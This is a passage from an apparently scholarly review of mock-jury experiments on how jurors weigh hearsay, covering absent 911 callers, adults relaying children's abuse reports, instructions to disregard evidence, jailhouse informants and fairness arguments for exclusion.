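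Sevier (2012), in *Omission Suspicion*, tested whether mock jurors think this way. His 120 participants, volunteers recruited around a Midwestern university, read about a man who had robbed a convenience store and shot the clerk. A witness had called 911 and named the robber, and the police had arrested the defendant a block away with $400 in his coat. In one version, the caller testified. In the others, the 911 operator testified instead, and participants read either that the caller had died of an unrelated illness, that the prosecutor was not sure the caller would be an effective witness under cross-examination, or no explanation at all. Sevier's 2023 experiment with a 911 call repeated most of this comparison, including a version in which the prosecutor shielded the caller from cross-examination.

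| Why jurors heard what they did | Guilt, 2012 | Strength of the prosecution's case, 2012 | Strength of the identification, 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| The caller testified | 5.22 | 5.11 | 5.51 |
| The caller had died | 5.19 | 4.97 | 4.69 |
| No explanation | 4.03 | 3.50 | Not tested |
| The prosecutor shielded the caller from questioning | 3.21 | 3.33 | 3.83 |

In both experiments, participants gave the hearsay much less weight when the prosecutor had shielded the caller than when the caller had died. The difference was very clear in the 2012 experiment but smaller in the 2023 one, where it was only marginally significant after a correction for multiple comparisons.

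It was reasonable for participants to treat the versions differently, even though the caller said the same thing in each. As Sevier argues, a party's choice not to call an available witness is itself evidence, because it suggests that the witness has weaknesses. The lawyer who hid the unreliable mechanics illustrates this. The jurors in that example went wrong by not asking why a mechanic was absent, whereas Sevier's participants did ask, or at least reacted when they learned the answer.

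Real prosecutors don't announce that their witness might do badly, so the participants who got no explanation are a better guide to what jurors do unprompted. Their guilt ratings averaged 4.03, more than a point below the average for live testimony, and most wrote that they were concerned that the caller hadn't testified.

Sevier also ran a subtler version, in which the information came out while the defence lawyer was questioning a police officer. In one group, the officer mentioned in passing that the caller had died. In the other, she said that he lived and worked nearby and that she had spoken to him that morning. When the lawyer asked whether the caller planned to testify, the prosecutor objected. Guilt ratings averaged 4.78 in the first group and 2.33 in the second. The objection was a fairly strong hint, but participants still had to infer that the prosecutor might be hiding the caller.

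Mock jurors also penalised defence lawyers who chose not to have a witness testify. In another follow-up, the caller had identified somebody other than the defendant, and the defence offered the call as hearsay. Five of 19 participants convicted when the caller had died, compared with 16 of 20 when the defence lawyer had chosen not to have him testify. Sevier found similar patterns in two civil cases. These experiments, unlike Kovera and colleagues', showed large effects on verdicts.

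It is debatable how much of this is careful inference. Participants also rated the caller himself as less moral when the prosecutor had shielded him (3.40) than when he had died (5.20), although he had only reported a robbery. In one follow-up, Sevier offered participants a ballpoint pen or a bottle of hand sanitiser as a reward. Nineteen of the 24 who read that the prosecutor had shielded the caller took the sanitiser, compared with 12 of the 25 who read that the caller had died. Sevier uses this to argue that people had a visceral reaction and were not just giving the answers they thought he wanted. But disgust at a lawyer's tactics is a poor basis for judging a declarant's reliability. The result also resembles those of priming experiments that other researchers have struggled to repeat.

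Some of the participants' own explanations are more reassuring. When Sevier asked why they had discounted the evidence, about six times as many mentioned doubting its trustworthiness as mentioned wanting to punish the prosecutor. He also tried to rule out that they merely thought the shielded caller was less credible, by giving the caller a criminal conviction in both versions. Participants still thought it much less appropriate to use hearsay when the prosecutor could have called him. That result doesn't rule it out, because people can disapprove of a tactic without changing their view of the evidence. But Sevier doesn't need to rule it out, since a belief that the shielded caller is less credible is what would make the discount reasonable.

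Suspicion of the lawyer doesn't help jurors when the declarant really is unavailable. In the 2012 experiment, participants thought the defendant about as likely to be guilty when the caller had died as when he testified (5.19 against 5.22). The groups were small, but judging by the spread of the ratings, any true discount was probably no more than about half a point. Yet the dead caller could have been as wrong about the robber as a living one, and no lawyer could question him about how well he had seen the man's face. The 2023 replication is more encouraging, because participants did discount the dead caller's identification.

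Another part of the 2012 experiment tested whether people distinguish strong hearsay from weak. Some participants read that the operator played a recording of the call, in which the caller described the robber as about 6'2" with a birthmark on his face. Others read that she gave the gist from memory, describing him as a little over six feet tall with "some sort of mark". Participants rated the gist a much worse substitute for the caller's testimony than the recording (3.23 against 5.01). When the prosecutor had shielded the caller, their guilt ratings were also lower with the gist (2.67 against 3.75). When the caller had died, guilt ratings were no lower with the gist than with the recording (5.39 against 5.00).

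That suggests that an innocent explanation made people less careful about the quality of the hearsay. But this result did not recur in the subtler version of the experiment, where guilt ratings after the caller had died were higher with the recording than with the gist (5.17 against 4.39). So it is still unclear whether people stop checking hearsay once they no longer suspect the lawyer.

Sevier recommends that judges let lawyers explain why a declarant is absent. This would be fair to a prosecutor whose witness has died, since jurors might otherwise suspect her of hiding him. It would also give lawyers a strong reason to make an absence look unavoidable, because in the 2012 study a good excuse raised the average guilt rating by more than a point compared with no explanation. Judges would need to check that the excuse was true, and might also remind jurors that it has no bearing on how well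 the declarant saw the crime.

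## How mock jurors weigh adults' reports of what children said

Sevier notes that most experiments comparing hearsay with live testimony involve children who allege abuse. These cases often lack physical evidence, and the child may be too young or too frightened to testify, so an adult repeats what the child said. *Khan*, the Canadian case about a girl and her doctor, followed this pattern. During the 1980s and 1990s, many American states passed special laws to admit such reports. *Child Witness Policy* (Marsil, Montoya and colleagues, 2002) cites a survey in which 72% of trial judges said they had admitted children's statements under hearsay exceptions, although judges were more likely to call this reform unfair than any other meant to help child witnesses.

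Jurors often hear the adult's report in addition to the child's testimony. John Myers and colleagues studied 42 jury trials in Sacramento and Phoenix, and in every one at least one child testified and at least one adult repeated what a child had said. In 41 of them, two or more adults did. In a Nevada case, *Felix v. State*, five adults repeated a child's accusations after she had testified, and the state's Supreme Court objected that so much repetition unfairly disadvantaged the accused. Lyon and Stolzenberg (2014) report in *Children's Memory for Conversations* that American prosecutors still tend to call the child. Most experiments, however, have tested what happens when the adult testifies instead of the child.

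### The child's testimony and the adult's report

In *The believability of hearsay testimony in a child sexual assault trial*, Golding and colleagues (1997) gave mock jurors a written summary of a case in which a girl aged 6 or 14 said her uncle had fondled her. In one version, the girl testified. In another, her mother or teacher repeated her account instead, and in a third, both the girl and the adult testified. In the fourth, the only prosecution witness was a cousin, who said the girl had spent the night at the uncle's house.

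Mock jurors believed the adult about as much as the child. They convicted at similar rates in the first three versions and significantly less often when they heard only from the cousin. So the hearsay affected verdicts, unlike the hearsay in Miene and colleagues' experiment with adult witnesses. Adding the adult's report to the girl's testimony made no significant difference, which suggests that jurors did not count the same story twice. But only one adult repeated the story, and real juries often hear from several.

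A second experiment added a four-year-old. When the child testified, about 85% of mock jurors convicted, whatever her age. When a teacher instead testified to what she had said, 95% convicted if she was four, 85% if six and 76% if fourteen. Perhaps jurors accept that a four-year-old can't testify but wonder why a fourteen-year-old doesn't, much as Sevier's participants wondered about the missing 911 caller.

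Equal conviction rates don't settle whether these jurors overvalued the hearsay. Nobody had questioned the child, and the adult could have misremembered what she said, but a child's testimony in court is not necessarily better than what she said earlier. Marsil and colleagues describe an experiment by Douglas Peters in which children watched a man pretend to steal money. When shown photographs, 75% picked out the thief. In a live line-up, with the man standing in front of them, only 33% did, and 58% said he wasn't there. If a defendant's presence has a similar effect in court, a child's earlier statement to her teacher could deserve as much weight as her testimony, or more.

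Other experiments have produced different results. David Ross and colleagues (1999) showed mock jurors a realistic videotaped trial in which either a girl or her mother described the abuse. Marsil and colleagues report that jurors convicted significantly more often after the girl's testimony. In a second experiment, which used a written summary, jurors convicted more often when the child's mother, doctor or teacher testified in her place than when she testified herself, but a neighbour's report gave the prosecution no such advantage.

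Ross and colleagues attribute the reversal to the credibility of the reporting witness. In the videotaped trial, the defendant was the girl's father, and her parents were going through a bitter divorce, so the mother had a motive to lie. In the written case, the defendant was a neighbour, and the adults had no obvious grudge. The explanation is plausible, and it would mean jurors were sensibly assessing the mother's own reliability as a witness. But the two experiments also differed in whether jurors could see the child.

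That second difference fits the other experiments fairly well. In *Effects of Suggestive Interviewing and Indirect Evidence on Child Credibility*, Tubb, Wood and Hosch (1999) gave 232 mock jurors written materials about an abuse case. Verdicts did not differ between those who read a child's testimony and those who read a police officer's report of it, even when the officer added that he found the child credible. In *The effect of hearsay witness age in a child sexual assault trial*, Golding (1999) also used a written summary, in which the reporting witness was 7, 16 or 25 years old.

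Accounts of that last experiment conflict. Marsil and colleagues say that jurors convicted more often when the girl's sister and a psychologist testified than when the girl did, while Sevier cites it as marginal evidence that they convicted more often after the girl's own testimony. Golding's summary is that jurors supported the girl as much when the reporting witness testified as when she testified herself. The safest reading is that the experiment found no clear difference.

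In the written cases, the adult's report did about as well with mock jurors as the child's testimony, or better, while in Ross and colleagues' video the child's testimony did better. Readers can't see the child's distress, so the written experiments probably overstate how well hearsay would do against the child's testimony in court.

### Seeing the child

Gail Goodman and colleagues (2006), whose work Sevier cites, staged the most realistic comparison. Some children in their experiment had experienced a mock crime, and the researchers coached others to say falsely that they had. Members of the public then served as jurors in elaborate mock trials, where they saw a child testify live, saw a child on videotape, or heard a social worker repeat what the child had said.

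Jurors who saw the child live thought she was less likely to be making false statements and felt more sympathy for her. Both reactions were associated with greater confidence that the defendant was guilty. This indirect effect on judgments of guilt is weaker evidence than a plain difference in verdicts would be, but it still suggests that jurors discount a child's account when an adult reports it.

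Jurors gave less weight to the social worker's report, but this did not make them more accurate. They had difficulty telling the truthful children from the coached ones in all three formats. If seeing a child makes jurors more inclined to believe her whether or not she is lying, they gave the report less weight more because they felt less sympathy than because they judged that evidence was missing. They would presumably have given too much weight to a coached child who testified in person.

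Adults have also been poor at detecting children's lies in other experiments. Quas's *(In)Accuracy of Adults' Deception Detection in Children Equal to Chance* pooled 45 experiments in which 7,893 adults judged 1,858 children, and found that the adults did about as well as chance. This weakens the argument that jurors need to watch a child testify, but not the argument for questioning the child.

Allison Redlich and colleagues (2002) compared real videotaped interviews of children with a police officer's report of the same interviews, using 170 mock jurors from the community. The format had no direct effect on how guilty the defendant seemed. Jurors who watched the video were more likely to think the child had told the interviewer everything, which made them more inclined to believe her. After deliberation, the format made no significant difference to how credible jurors found the witnesses.

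### When an adult has put words in the child's mouth

A young child may lie, but she may also sincerely repeat something false that an adult suggested to her, which is perhaps more worrying. Maithilee Pathak and William Thompson (1999) tested whether jurors can allow for this possibility when they hear the child's statement from somebody else.

They used a simple event whose facts were known. Children watched a man playing a janitor, who either cleaned some toys or played with them. An hour later, interviewers questioned each child on videotape, some neutrally and others suggestively. Thompson had already used this set-up with 56 five- and six-year-olds, as Thompson, Clarke-Stewart and Lepore (1997) describe in *What Did the Janitor Do?* Children asked neutral questions described the janitor's behaviour accurately, while suggestive questions led children to describe it wrongly.

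In the first experiment, 112 adults watched one of these interviews and then recounted on camera what the child had said. They recognised suggestive questioning and thought it had influenced the child, whatever the researchers had told them beforehand about the janitor. Still, those who watched a neutral interview were better at working out what he had done. This is understandable, because someone who knows that an interviewer pushed a child still doesn't know what the child would have said otherwise.

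In the second experiment, 104 mock jurors watched one of those adults' accounts. They too judged the janitor's behaviour more accurately when the original interview had been neutral, and they gave no weight to the inaccurate statements that suggestion had drawn out. If a child would have given the same answer whatever the janitor did, the answer has a likelihood ratio of 1 and deserves no weight. This result is some of the best evidence that jurors can handle hearsay from an unreliable declarant.

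Marsil and colleagues describe the same experiment much less favourably. They say that the mock jurors could not judge how far suggestive questioning had influenced the child, but in their discussion they say that jurors realised the interview was suggestive and did not allow enough for it. The lower accuracy after suggestive interviews doesn't distinguish these readings from the more favourable one. Since the janitor did one of two things, a juror who ignores a false report and guesses will be right about half the time, while a juror who believes it will usually be wrong. Both will do worse than a juror who hears an accurate report.

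The favourable reading and the first of Marsil and colleagues' two descriptions can both be true. A juror might disregard an account because it sounds halting or odd, without knowing that the interviewer's questions caused this. But this can happen only if the adult passes on whatever sounds wrong. The adults in this experiment were well placed to do so because they had watched somebody else ask the questions and had noticed that the questions were suggestive. In an abuse trial, the reporting witness has often asked the questions herself and may not realise that they were suggestive.

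### What adults remember of their own interviews

Bruck and colleagues (1999), in *The accuracy of mothers' memories of conversations with their preschool children*, call it an "untested presumption" that adults without a motive to lie can accurately recall what a child told them. In their experiment, mothers asked their children about a play session at preschool and described the conversation three days later. The mothers had particular trouble remembering whether the child had volunteered something or answered a prompt, and even whether they or the child had said it. Warning half the mothers that the study was about memory made no difference.

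Professionals remember more but have a similar weakness. Warren and Woodall (1999), in *The reliability of hearsay testimony*, asked 27 experienced interviewers to question preschool children about a magic show or a pretend visit to the doctor. When the interviewers described the interviews immediately afterwards, they remembered most of what the children had reported but only about a fifth of the specific questions and answers.

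Michael Lamb and colleagues (2000) tested whether notes would help by checking audio recordings of 20 interviews with alleged victims in Israel against the notes that eight trained investigators had made at the time, which were supposed to be verbatim. The table compares the three studies, though their measures were not identical.

| Source of the report | Main events or central details kept | Details kept | Interviewer's own words kept |
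|---|---|---|---|
| Mothers, three days later | 66% | 35% | Poor recall |
| Professionals, immediately afterwards | 83% | 65% | About 20% of questions and answers |
| Investigators' notes | 82% | 75% | 43% |

The Israeli investigators almost never wrote down something the child had not said, but their notes had important omissions. Campbell (2002) reports in *Interviewing Children* that they left out 53% of their suggestive statements and tended to record closed questions as open ones. Warren and Woodall's interviewers also misreported their questions. More than 80% were specific or closed, and 16% were leading, yet most of the interviewers insisted that they had mainly asked open questions.

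One interview that Campbell reprints illustrates the damage. During the pretend visit to the doctor, a woman called Traci had put a boy's arm on a scale. The boy told the interviewer that Traci had "put something on it". The interviewer misunderstood and asked, "Some paint on it?" The boy agreed and, when questioned further, added that the paint was black and had come off while he was asleep at home. The interviewer later reported that Traci had painted the boy's whole arm black, but did not mention having been the first to mention paint.

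Campbell, a psychologist arguing for compulsory videotaping, naturally chose striking examples, but the averages show the same pattern. Warren and Woodall's interviewers recalled 60% of the children's errors, almost as high as the 65% for details in general. A child's mistake is therefore much more likely to reach the jury than the question that produced it.

In an invented example, children asked only open questions mention paint in 40 of 100 cases where there was some and in 2 of 100 where there was none, a likelihood ratio of 20. Children asked "Some paint on it?" say yes in 90 of 100 cases where there was paint and in 60 of 100 where there was none, a ratio of 1.5. If interviewers ask both kinds of question equally often, jurors who hear only that the child mentioned paint should use a ratio of about 2. Jurors who assume that the question was open will use 20. Excluding the statement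 would bring them closer to the right weight, because it is equivalent to using a ratio of 1.

### Whether jurors notice poor interviewing

Julie Buck and colleagues (2004), whom Sevier cites on what second-hand reports lose, tested whether this loss affects verdicts. They had 360 mock jurors read either an interview with a child, aged 4 or 10, or the interviewer's testimony about it. The interview was poor, typical or good. Jurors who read the good interview itself were more likely to convict than those who read the poor or typical one. Among jurors who read the interviewer's testimony, the quality of the interview made no significant difference.

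Only about 60 people read each kind of interview in each form, so the study could have missed a modest effect of quality in the second group. Still, one would expect this result if the interviewer's testimony left out the signs of poor questioning. Jurors who receive such testimony can still remember that the questions are missing and give every such report less weight.

In *The Believability of Children and Their Interviewers' Hearsay Testimony* (Warren, Nunez and colleagues, 2002), college students read an interview with a child, the interviewer's verbatim account of it, or the interviewer's summary of what the child had said. Those who read only the summary rated the interview as better and sometimes found the child's statements more believable, including false ones. Students also rated the interviewers as more accurate and truthful than the children. People who trust an interviewer's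 honesty may forget that an honest interviewer can faithfully repeat something she unwittingly taught the child to say.

This experiment helps to explain why Pathak and Thompson's jurors did so well and Buck and colleagues' did not. Jurors seem able to allow for suggestion when the report contains some sign of it, but they tend to assume the interview was sound when the report contains none. Warren and colleagues come closest to testing this, because a verbatim account includes the interviewer's questions and a summary omits them. The explanation is still tentative, since the experiments also differed in their cases, witnesses and whether jurors watched or read the testimony. Most of this work dates from 1997 to 2006. A new experiment could settle the matter by having the same witness give the same report with and without the leading questions.

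Cross-examination offers only partial help. A defence lawyer can ask the interviewer whether she used leading questions, but if she sincerely remembers asking open ones, her answer will make the report more convincing. Friedman and Ceci (2000), in *The Suggestibility of Children*, therefore recommend videotaping every interview in a criminal abuse investigation unless there is an emergency. A recording would let jurors hear who first mentioned the paint. But it can't recover a worried parent's earlier questions, and the child may already be repeating what she learned from them by the time a professional records an interview.

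## When jurors fail to discount second-hand statements

In experiments with several kinds of second-hand statement, mock jurors have reached much the same verdicts even when a judge or witness had pointed out a problem with the statement. This is more worrying than when jurors fail to allow for a leading question because nobody told them about it.

A juror who gives hearsay some weight after the judge tells her to ignore it has disobeyed, but she hasn't necessarily overvalued it. If the hearsay was worth something as evidence, her view of the case may be more accurate than that of a juror who obeyed.

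### Hearsay that reaches jurors through an expert

Suppose the cyclist calls an engineer, who testifies that worn brakes caused the accident. She says she examined the car and spoke to the mechanic, who told her the brakes were wearing out. Some courts let jurors hear the mechanic's statement if the judge gives a limiting instruction, which tells them they may use it to decide how far to trust the engineer's opinion, but not as proof that the brakes were bad.

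This instruction is much harder to follow than the one about the driver's warning, because the mechanic's statement supports the engineer's opinion only if the mechanic was right. A juror can hardly judge the engineer's reasons without asking whether the brakes really were failing.

In *Expert Evidence and Hearsay* (Schuller, 1995), one hundred psychology students acted as jurors in the trial of a woman who said she had killed her abusive husband in self-defence. In all four versions of the trial, a defence expert testified about battered woman syndrome, a set of psychological effects that some experts attribute to repeated abuse. When the students learned of events only through the expert's hearsay, they thought the events less likely to have happened than when the trial included independent evidence of them. The hearsay still affected their verdicts, mainly by changing how likely they thought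 the events were rather than what they thought of the expert's testimony.

The students therefore used the hearsay mostly in the way that courts forbid, but they also discounted it. This experiment, like other mock-jury experiments, doesn't show whether they discounted it enough. Suppose that the mechanic's remark deserves a likelihood ratio of 8, that the judge in effect tells jurors to use 1, and that they use 3. On a logarithmic scale, they are about half as far from the right answer as if they had obeyed. Schuller's result is a good reason to distrust the instruction but a poor reason to exclude the evidence. A judge could instead tell jurors that nobody has questioned the mechanic, and that the engineer's opinion is weaker if the mechanic was wrong.

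The case for exclusion is stronger when two people are on trial together and one has confessed to the police and named the other. The confession is admissible against the man who made it, but it is hearsay against his co-defendant. In *Bruton v. United States* (1968), the Supreme Court held that telling jurors to use such a confession against only one of the two was not enough, because of "the risk that the jury will not, or cannot, follow instructions". According to the legal text *§ 8.06 Effectiveness of Limiting Instructions*, this is one of the few times the Court has rejected the maxim that juries do as judges tell them. A man who has confessed often has a reason to shift the blame, as Cobham did, and he can refuse to testify. His statement may therefore deserve very little weight against the other defendant, and exclusion is easiest to justify for evidence of that kind. Separate trials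 would also avoid the problem.

### Telling jurors to disregard what they heard

Witnesses sometimes blurt out hearsay before a lawyer can object, and the judge then usually tells the jurors to disregard it. Many lawyers think this instruction is useless. In 1949 Justice Robert Jackson of the Supreme Court called the belief that instructions can undo the damage an "unmitigated fiction".

The largest review of the experiments seems to support him. Steblay, Hosch and colleagues (2006), in *The Impact on Juror Verdicts of Judicial Instruction to Disregard Inadmissible Evidence*, combined 48 studies with 8,474 participants. Inadmissible evidence reliably shifted verdicts toward the side it favored, and telling jurors to ignore it did not effectively eliminate this shift. The Jury Expert (2014), a magazine for trial consultants, cites the review as finding that verdicts did not vary with such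 instructions. That is a stronger claim, since an instruction can reduce an effect without eliminating it.

In *Evidentiary Instructions and the Jury as Other*, Sklansky (2013) argues that lawyers and psychologists often make this mistake. He lists 33 published studies of instructions to disregard evidence or limit its use. The instructions worked in some studies, failed in others, and backfired in a few. In one study from the 1950s, jurors awarded more damages after a judge told them to disregard the defendant's insurance.

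Many of the experiments compare jurors who were told to ignore evidence they had heard with jurors who never heard it. Sklansky points out that this tests whether the instruction works perfectly. To learn whether it works at all, researchers also need a group that hears the evidence without any instruction. He also found that later writers have misreported results. In an experiment at the London School of Economics, an instruction completely removed the effect of a defendant's previous conviction in both a rape case and a theft case, but others have since written that it worked in only one of the cases, worked slightly, or did not work.

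Only one of Sklansky's 33 summaries mentions hearsay. It describes a 1995 study by the psychologist Kerri Pickel, in which students listened to a recording of a theft trial. All but a control group heard evidence against the defendant that was either hearsay or a previous conviction. The judge either admitted this evidence over the defence's objection or ruled it inadmissible, with or without explaining the legal reason. The students followed the instruction to disregard hearsay whether or not the judge explained the ruling. They disregarded the previous conviction only when the judge gave no explanation.

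Pickel's follow-up suggested that students had different views on the fairness of using hearsay and of using previous convictions. That makes sense, because ordinary people can appreciate the legal objection to hearsay, which is that nobody has questioned the person who said it. Excluding previous convictions requires jurors to set aside something that many of them probably think is informative. Saul Kassin and Samuel Sommers found a similar difference in 1997 with a secretly recorded conversation. Mock jurors disregarded the recording when the judge said it was unreliable, but did so less consistently when he said the police had obtained it illegally. Hearsay may therefore be one of the easier kinds of evidence to disregard, although a single set of experiments with students can't establish that.

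A recent attempt to design a better instruction had weaker results than its summary suggests. Sandberg, Neal and O'Hara (2024), in *Can Jurors Disregard Inadmissible Evidence?*, combined four methods:

- The defence lawyer questioned why the prosecutor had brought up the evidence.
- The judge explained why the evidence had little value.
- Jurors promised at the start to disregard anything inadmissible.
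- Jurors wrote advice for future jurors on how to do so.

In the main test, 624 people read about a fatal shooting in a bar fight, and the inadmissible evidence was an old conviction. The odds of conviction were about 1.5 times as high with the judge's instruction alone as with the instruction and all four methods. This difference was barely significant, and only on a one-tailed test. The old conviction had no detectable effect on verdicts, so there was nothing for the instruction to remove, but Sandberg and colleagues also conclude that the instruction alone again failed to protect defendants.

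The four methods together also produced fewer convictions than when people never heard about the old conviction. One likely reason is that the defence lawyer suggested the prosecutor had brought it up because her case was weak. That argument could make jurors doubt the whole prosecution, whether or not they disregarded the old conviction.

Sklansky concludes that limiting instructions work better when the judge gives a reason, when they come at the end of the trial and when jurors deliberate. This favours improving the instructions on hearsay by having the judge tell jurors what nobody had a chance to ask the declarant. Because instructions can fail, judges also have a reason to rule on doubtful evidence before jurors hear it. But those failures can't show which evidence should be excluded, because a juror who fails to disregard a statement may still give it no more weight than it deserves.

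### Confessions reported by informants

The best evidence that jurors overvalue second-hand statements concerns statements that American law doesn't class as hearsay. Suppose Danny is in jail awaiting trial for snatching the bag, and his cellmate testifies that Danny admitted it. The cellmate is repeating what someone said out of court, as a hearsay witness does, but under Rule 801 a party's own statement is not hearsay when the other side offers it. The usual objection that a party can't cross-examine the person who made the statement doesn't apply, because Danny made it himself.

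The main danger here is that the cellmate invented Danny's confession to get a shorter sentence. Danny's lawyer can cross-examine the cellmate about this, so the usual objection to hearsay has little force. If cross-examination were enough to protect jurors, they should judge this evidence well.

In practice, jurors have sometimes been very bad at discounting second-hand statements. *Law, Research, and Recommendations Regarding Jailhouse Informant Witnesses* (Mecikalski, Street and colleagues, 2025) describes the case of Curtis Flowers, whom Mississippi tried six times for the murder of four people at a furniture shop in 1996. Three jailhouse informants each testified in one or more of the trials that he had confessed to them, and all three later admitted lying. Four of the six juries convicted him, and the case ended only in 2020. Another informant, Leslie Vernon White, showed on television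 in 1989 how he could phone officials, pose as a police officer and collect details that only the criminal should have known.

Mecikalski and colleagues also report that informants testified at trial in nearly 46% of the first 111 death-row exonerations since the 1970s. This shows that juries can believe false informants, but not how often informants lie or how often juries detect the lies, because the count includes only exonerations.

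Jeffrey Neuschatz and colleagues published the first experiments on jailhouse informants in 2008. Mock jurors read a murder trial in which a jailhouse informant, an accomplice or an ordinary member of the public said the defendant had confessed to him. Some also read that the witness would get leniency or a reward for testifying. A control group read a version with no reported confession. *Do Judicial Instructions Aid in Distinguishing Between Reliable and Unreliable Jailhouse Informants?* reports that in the first experiment, 60% of those who read the jailhouse informant's testimony convicted, compared with 32% of those who read no such testimony.

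The incentive made no significant difference to verdicts, even though over 90% of people in the second experiment correctly recalled whether there was one. When asked why the witness had testified, only 15% gave purely external reasons, such as the reward. The rest mentioned personal reasons, such as guilt or sympathy for the victim's family, alone or together with the reward. Neuschatz and colleagues see this as the fundamental attribution error, the tendency to explain people's behavior by their character and neglect their circumstances.

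In a 2012 follow-up, some participants learned that the informant had already testified as an informant in five or twenty other cases. This made no significant difference either, nor did testimony from an expert who explained why such witnesses are unreliable. The result for twenty cases is especially striking because few prisoners would hear confessions from twenty others, so jurors should strongly suspect that such a witness invents confessions in exchange for benefits.

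Stacy Wetmore and colleagues (2014) compared reported confessions with direct ones by giving people summaries of four cases, with a different kind of key evidence in each. In three of the four, both a defendant's own confession and an informant's report of one produced more convictions than an eyewitness did. There was no significant difference between the two kinds of confession. In Sevier's robbery case, by contrast, participants became less sure of guilt with each retelling. This may be because people expect a long story to get garbled but think "I did it" is too simple for that. With a confession, they would then have to worry only about lying, which they are bad at detecting. When Kassin asked students and police officers to judge prisoners' confessions, they accepted 64% of the true ones and 56% of the false ones.

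### What an informant's word is worth

Christopher Robertson and Alex Winkelman (2017) provide some of the numbers needed to estimate how much weight to give a reported confession. They asked people to imagine being in prison while detectives looked for evidence against another inmate. If the inmate had confessed to them, 94% were willing to testify. If he hadn't, 7% were willing to lie for the smallest incentive, and 20% had agreed by the time they were offered the largest, which was immunity and financial support.

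Taken at face value, these figures imply a likelihood ratio of about 13 with the smallest incentive (94% divided by 7%) and just under 5 with the largest. These ratios are for whether Danny confessed, and jurors would still have to infer from that whether he did it. The figures are only a rough guide, because people imagining themselves in prison may not behave like prisoners, but they suggest that jurors should pay attention to the size of the incentive.

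The likelihood ratio can be much lower if several inmates had the chance to testify. Suppose detectives make the largest offer to ten of them, and each decides independently. If Danny confessed to nobody, there is still an 89% chance that at least one will say he did. If he confessed to one of them, the chance is 99%. An informant coming forward then has a likelihood ratio of only 1.1. Jurors who see a single informant, and don't know about the other nine, can't make this adjustment. Mecikalski and colleagues describe records from Los Angeles and Orange County showing that inmates were strategically housed near particular defendants to collect evidence, so prosecutors may have some control over who gets the opportunity.

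Later experiments have had mixed results on whether jurors ignore incentives. *Secondary confessions* (Maeder and Pica, 2014) varied the size of a sentence reduction. Mock jurors convicted less often when there was an incentive than when there was none, but its size did not matter. *Juror Perceptions of Incentivized Informant Testimony* (Shaw, 2021) found the same pattern with 886 people who watched a video. They rated the informant as less credible, and were less likely to convict, if he was getting something in return for testifying. But taking ten years off his 20-year sentence did not have a significantly different effect from taking off one.

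Shaw argues that earlier studies were limited by their materials and had too few participants. Her larger experiment makes it hard to claim that jurors generally ignore incentives. They seem to notice that a witness has been rewarded but not to consider how large the reward was. That is less serious than ignoring incentives altogether, but it is still an error if larger rewards produce more lies.

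Deliberation may help as well. Golding, Neuschatz and colleagues (2022), in *The Influence of Jailhouse Informant Testimony on Jury Deliberation*, had 291 students decide a murder case in juries of five or six. Juries that heard an informant convicted more often than those that didn't. But people who first voted guilty were more likely to change their minds during deliberation than those who first voted not guilty. Both sides spent much of their time arguing about the informant, so they at least discussed his reliability.

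A reported confession can also change how people see the other evidence. In an experiment by Baylee Jenkins and colleagues (2021), participants compared the handwriting on a robber's note with the suspect's. They were more likely to see a match if an informant had reported that the suspect confessed and had described the crime accurately. In another experiment, people watched surveillance video of a robbery and picked the robber from a line-up. When an informant's testimony then contradicted their choice, 80% changed it. A juror influenced like this may think she has two independent pieces of evidence when one has shaped the other. Telling her to disregard the informant would not necessarily change how the handwriting looks to her.

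This makes a stronger case for exclusion than the experiments on ordinary hearsay do. If an informant's report has a likelihood ratio of 1.1, jurors who treat it as even 1.3 would be more accurate without it. But some informants deserve belief. An informant might tell police where to find a weapon when he could only have learned the location from the defendant, and police can check what he says. Banning all informants would lose that evidence. Mecikalski and colleagues report that experts recommend a pretrial hearing, which would let a judge exclude the least reliable informants and allow the others to testify.

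Jurors also need more information about the informants they do hear. Since *Giglio v. United States* (1972), American prosecutors have had to disclose any promises they make to a witness. The rule doesn't cover a reward the witness merely hopes for, and prosecutors may settle the benefits only after the trial. Shaw's findings suggest that better disclosure would affect verdicts. Disclosure would be more useful if jurors also learned how many other inmates had the same opportunity, and if the judge explained why that matters.

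### Forgetting where a claim came from

A juror could discount a statement correctly when she hears it and still overvalue it a week later. She might remember that the brakes were failing but forget that she heard this only from a passenger, who had heard it from a mechanic. In what psychologists call the sleeper effect, a message becomes more persuasive over time because people stop connecting it with its doubtful source. Mock-jury experiments usually collect verdicts in the same session as the evidence, so they are poorly suited to detecting this. The sleeper effect is one of the better reasons to wonder whether jurors in long trials discount hearsay as much as Sevier's participants did.

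Lawyers in closing arguments and other jurors can remind a juror that a claim was second-hand, but such reminders are rare in everyday life. She is most likely to forget when the claim was a passing remark in a long trial and neither lawyer mentioned it again. Excluding hearsay would prevent this, but so would a short reminder from the judge, just before deliberations, of which claims came from people the jurors never heard.

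## Reasons for exclusion that do not depend on juror error

If jurors gave all hearsay exactly the weight it deserved, the accuracy argument for excluding it would fail. A court might still exclude hearsay because it is unfair to the accused or because exclusion pushes lawyers to call better witnesses. Exclusion might also discourage people from inventing statements and make the public more willing to accept verdicts.

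### Fairness to the accused

Suppose the other evidence makes it 85% likely that Danny is guilty, the jurors need to be 90% sure to convict, and the bystander's shout has a likelihood ratio of 3. Jurors who weigh the shout correctly will be about 94% sure and will convict. Danny will then go to prison because of a statement by a man he never had a chance to question, even though the jurors made no mistake.

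Sevier thinks the hearsay rule should protect a litigant's dignity by letting him face and cross-examine his accuser. On this fairness view, the litigant is entitled to that chance whether or not it would change the verdict. Sevier notes that the legal scholar H. L. Ho made a similar argument, without drawing on psychology, in *A Theory of Hearsay* (1999).

Danny has a reason to want cross-examination even if its main value is exposing errors and the jurors have already allowed for possible errors. A correct allowance would keep his risk of a wrongful conviction no higher than the standard of proof accepts, but it is based on how often bystanders in general make mistakes, and Danny wants to show that this one did. He can reasonably object to being treated as an average case when the evidence about his own case was never explored.

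This argument justifies only part of the hearsay rule. If Danny's lawyer found a shopper who had heard the bystander admit that he might have named the wrong man, the rule could exclude the shopper's testimony too, and fairness to the accused would not justify excluding it. The argument is also weaker when the declarant has died, because the prosecutor isn't withholding anyone from questioning.

### Why a judge's finding of reliability is not enough

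In the United States, a version of the fairness argument is constitutional law. The Confrontation Clause of the Sixth Amendment gives an accused person the right "to be confronted with the witnesses against him". For 24 years the Supreme Court interpreted this right using the test from *Ohio v. Roberts* (1980). *Avoiding Trial by Rumor* (Epstein, 2008) explains that hearsay satisfied the test if it fell within a long-standing exception or if a judge found particular reasons to trust it.

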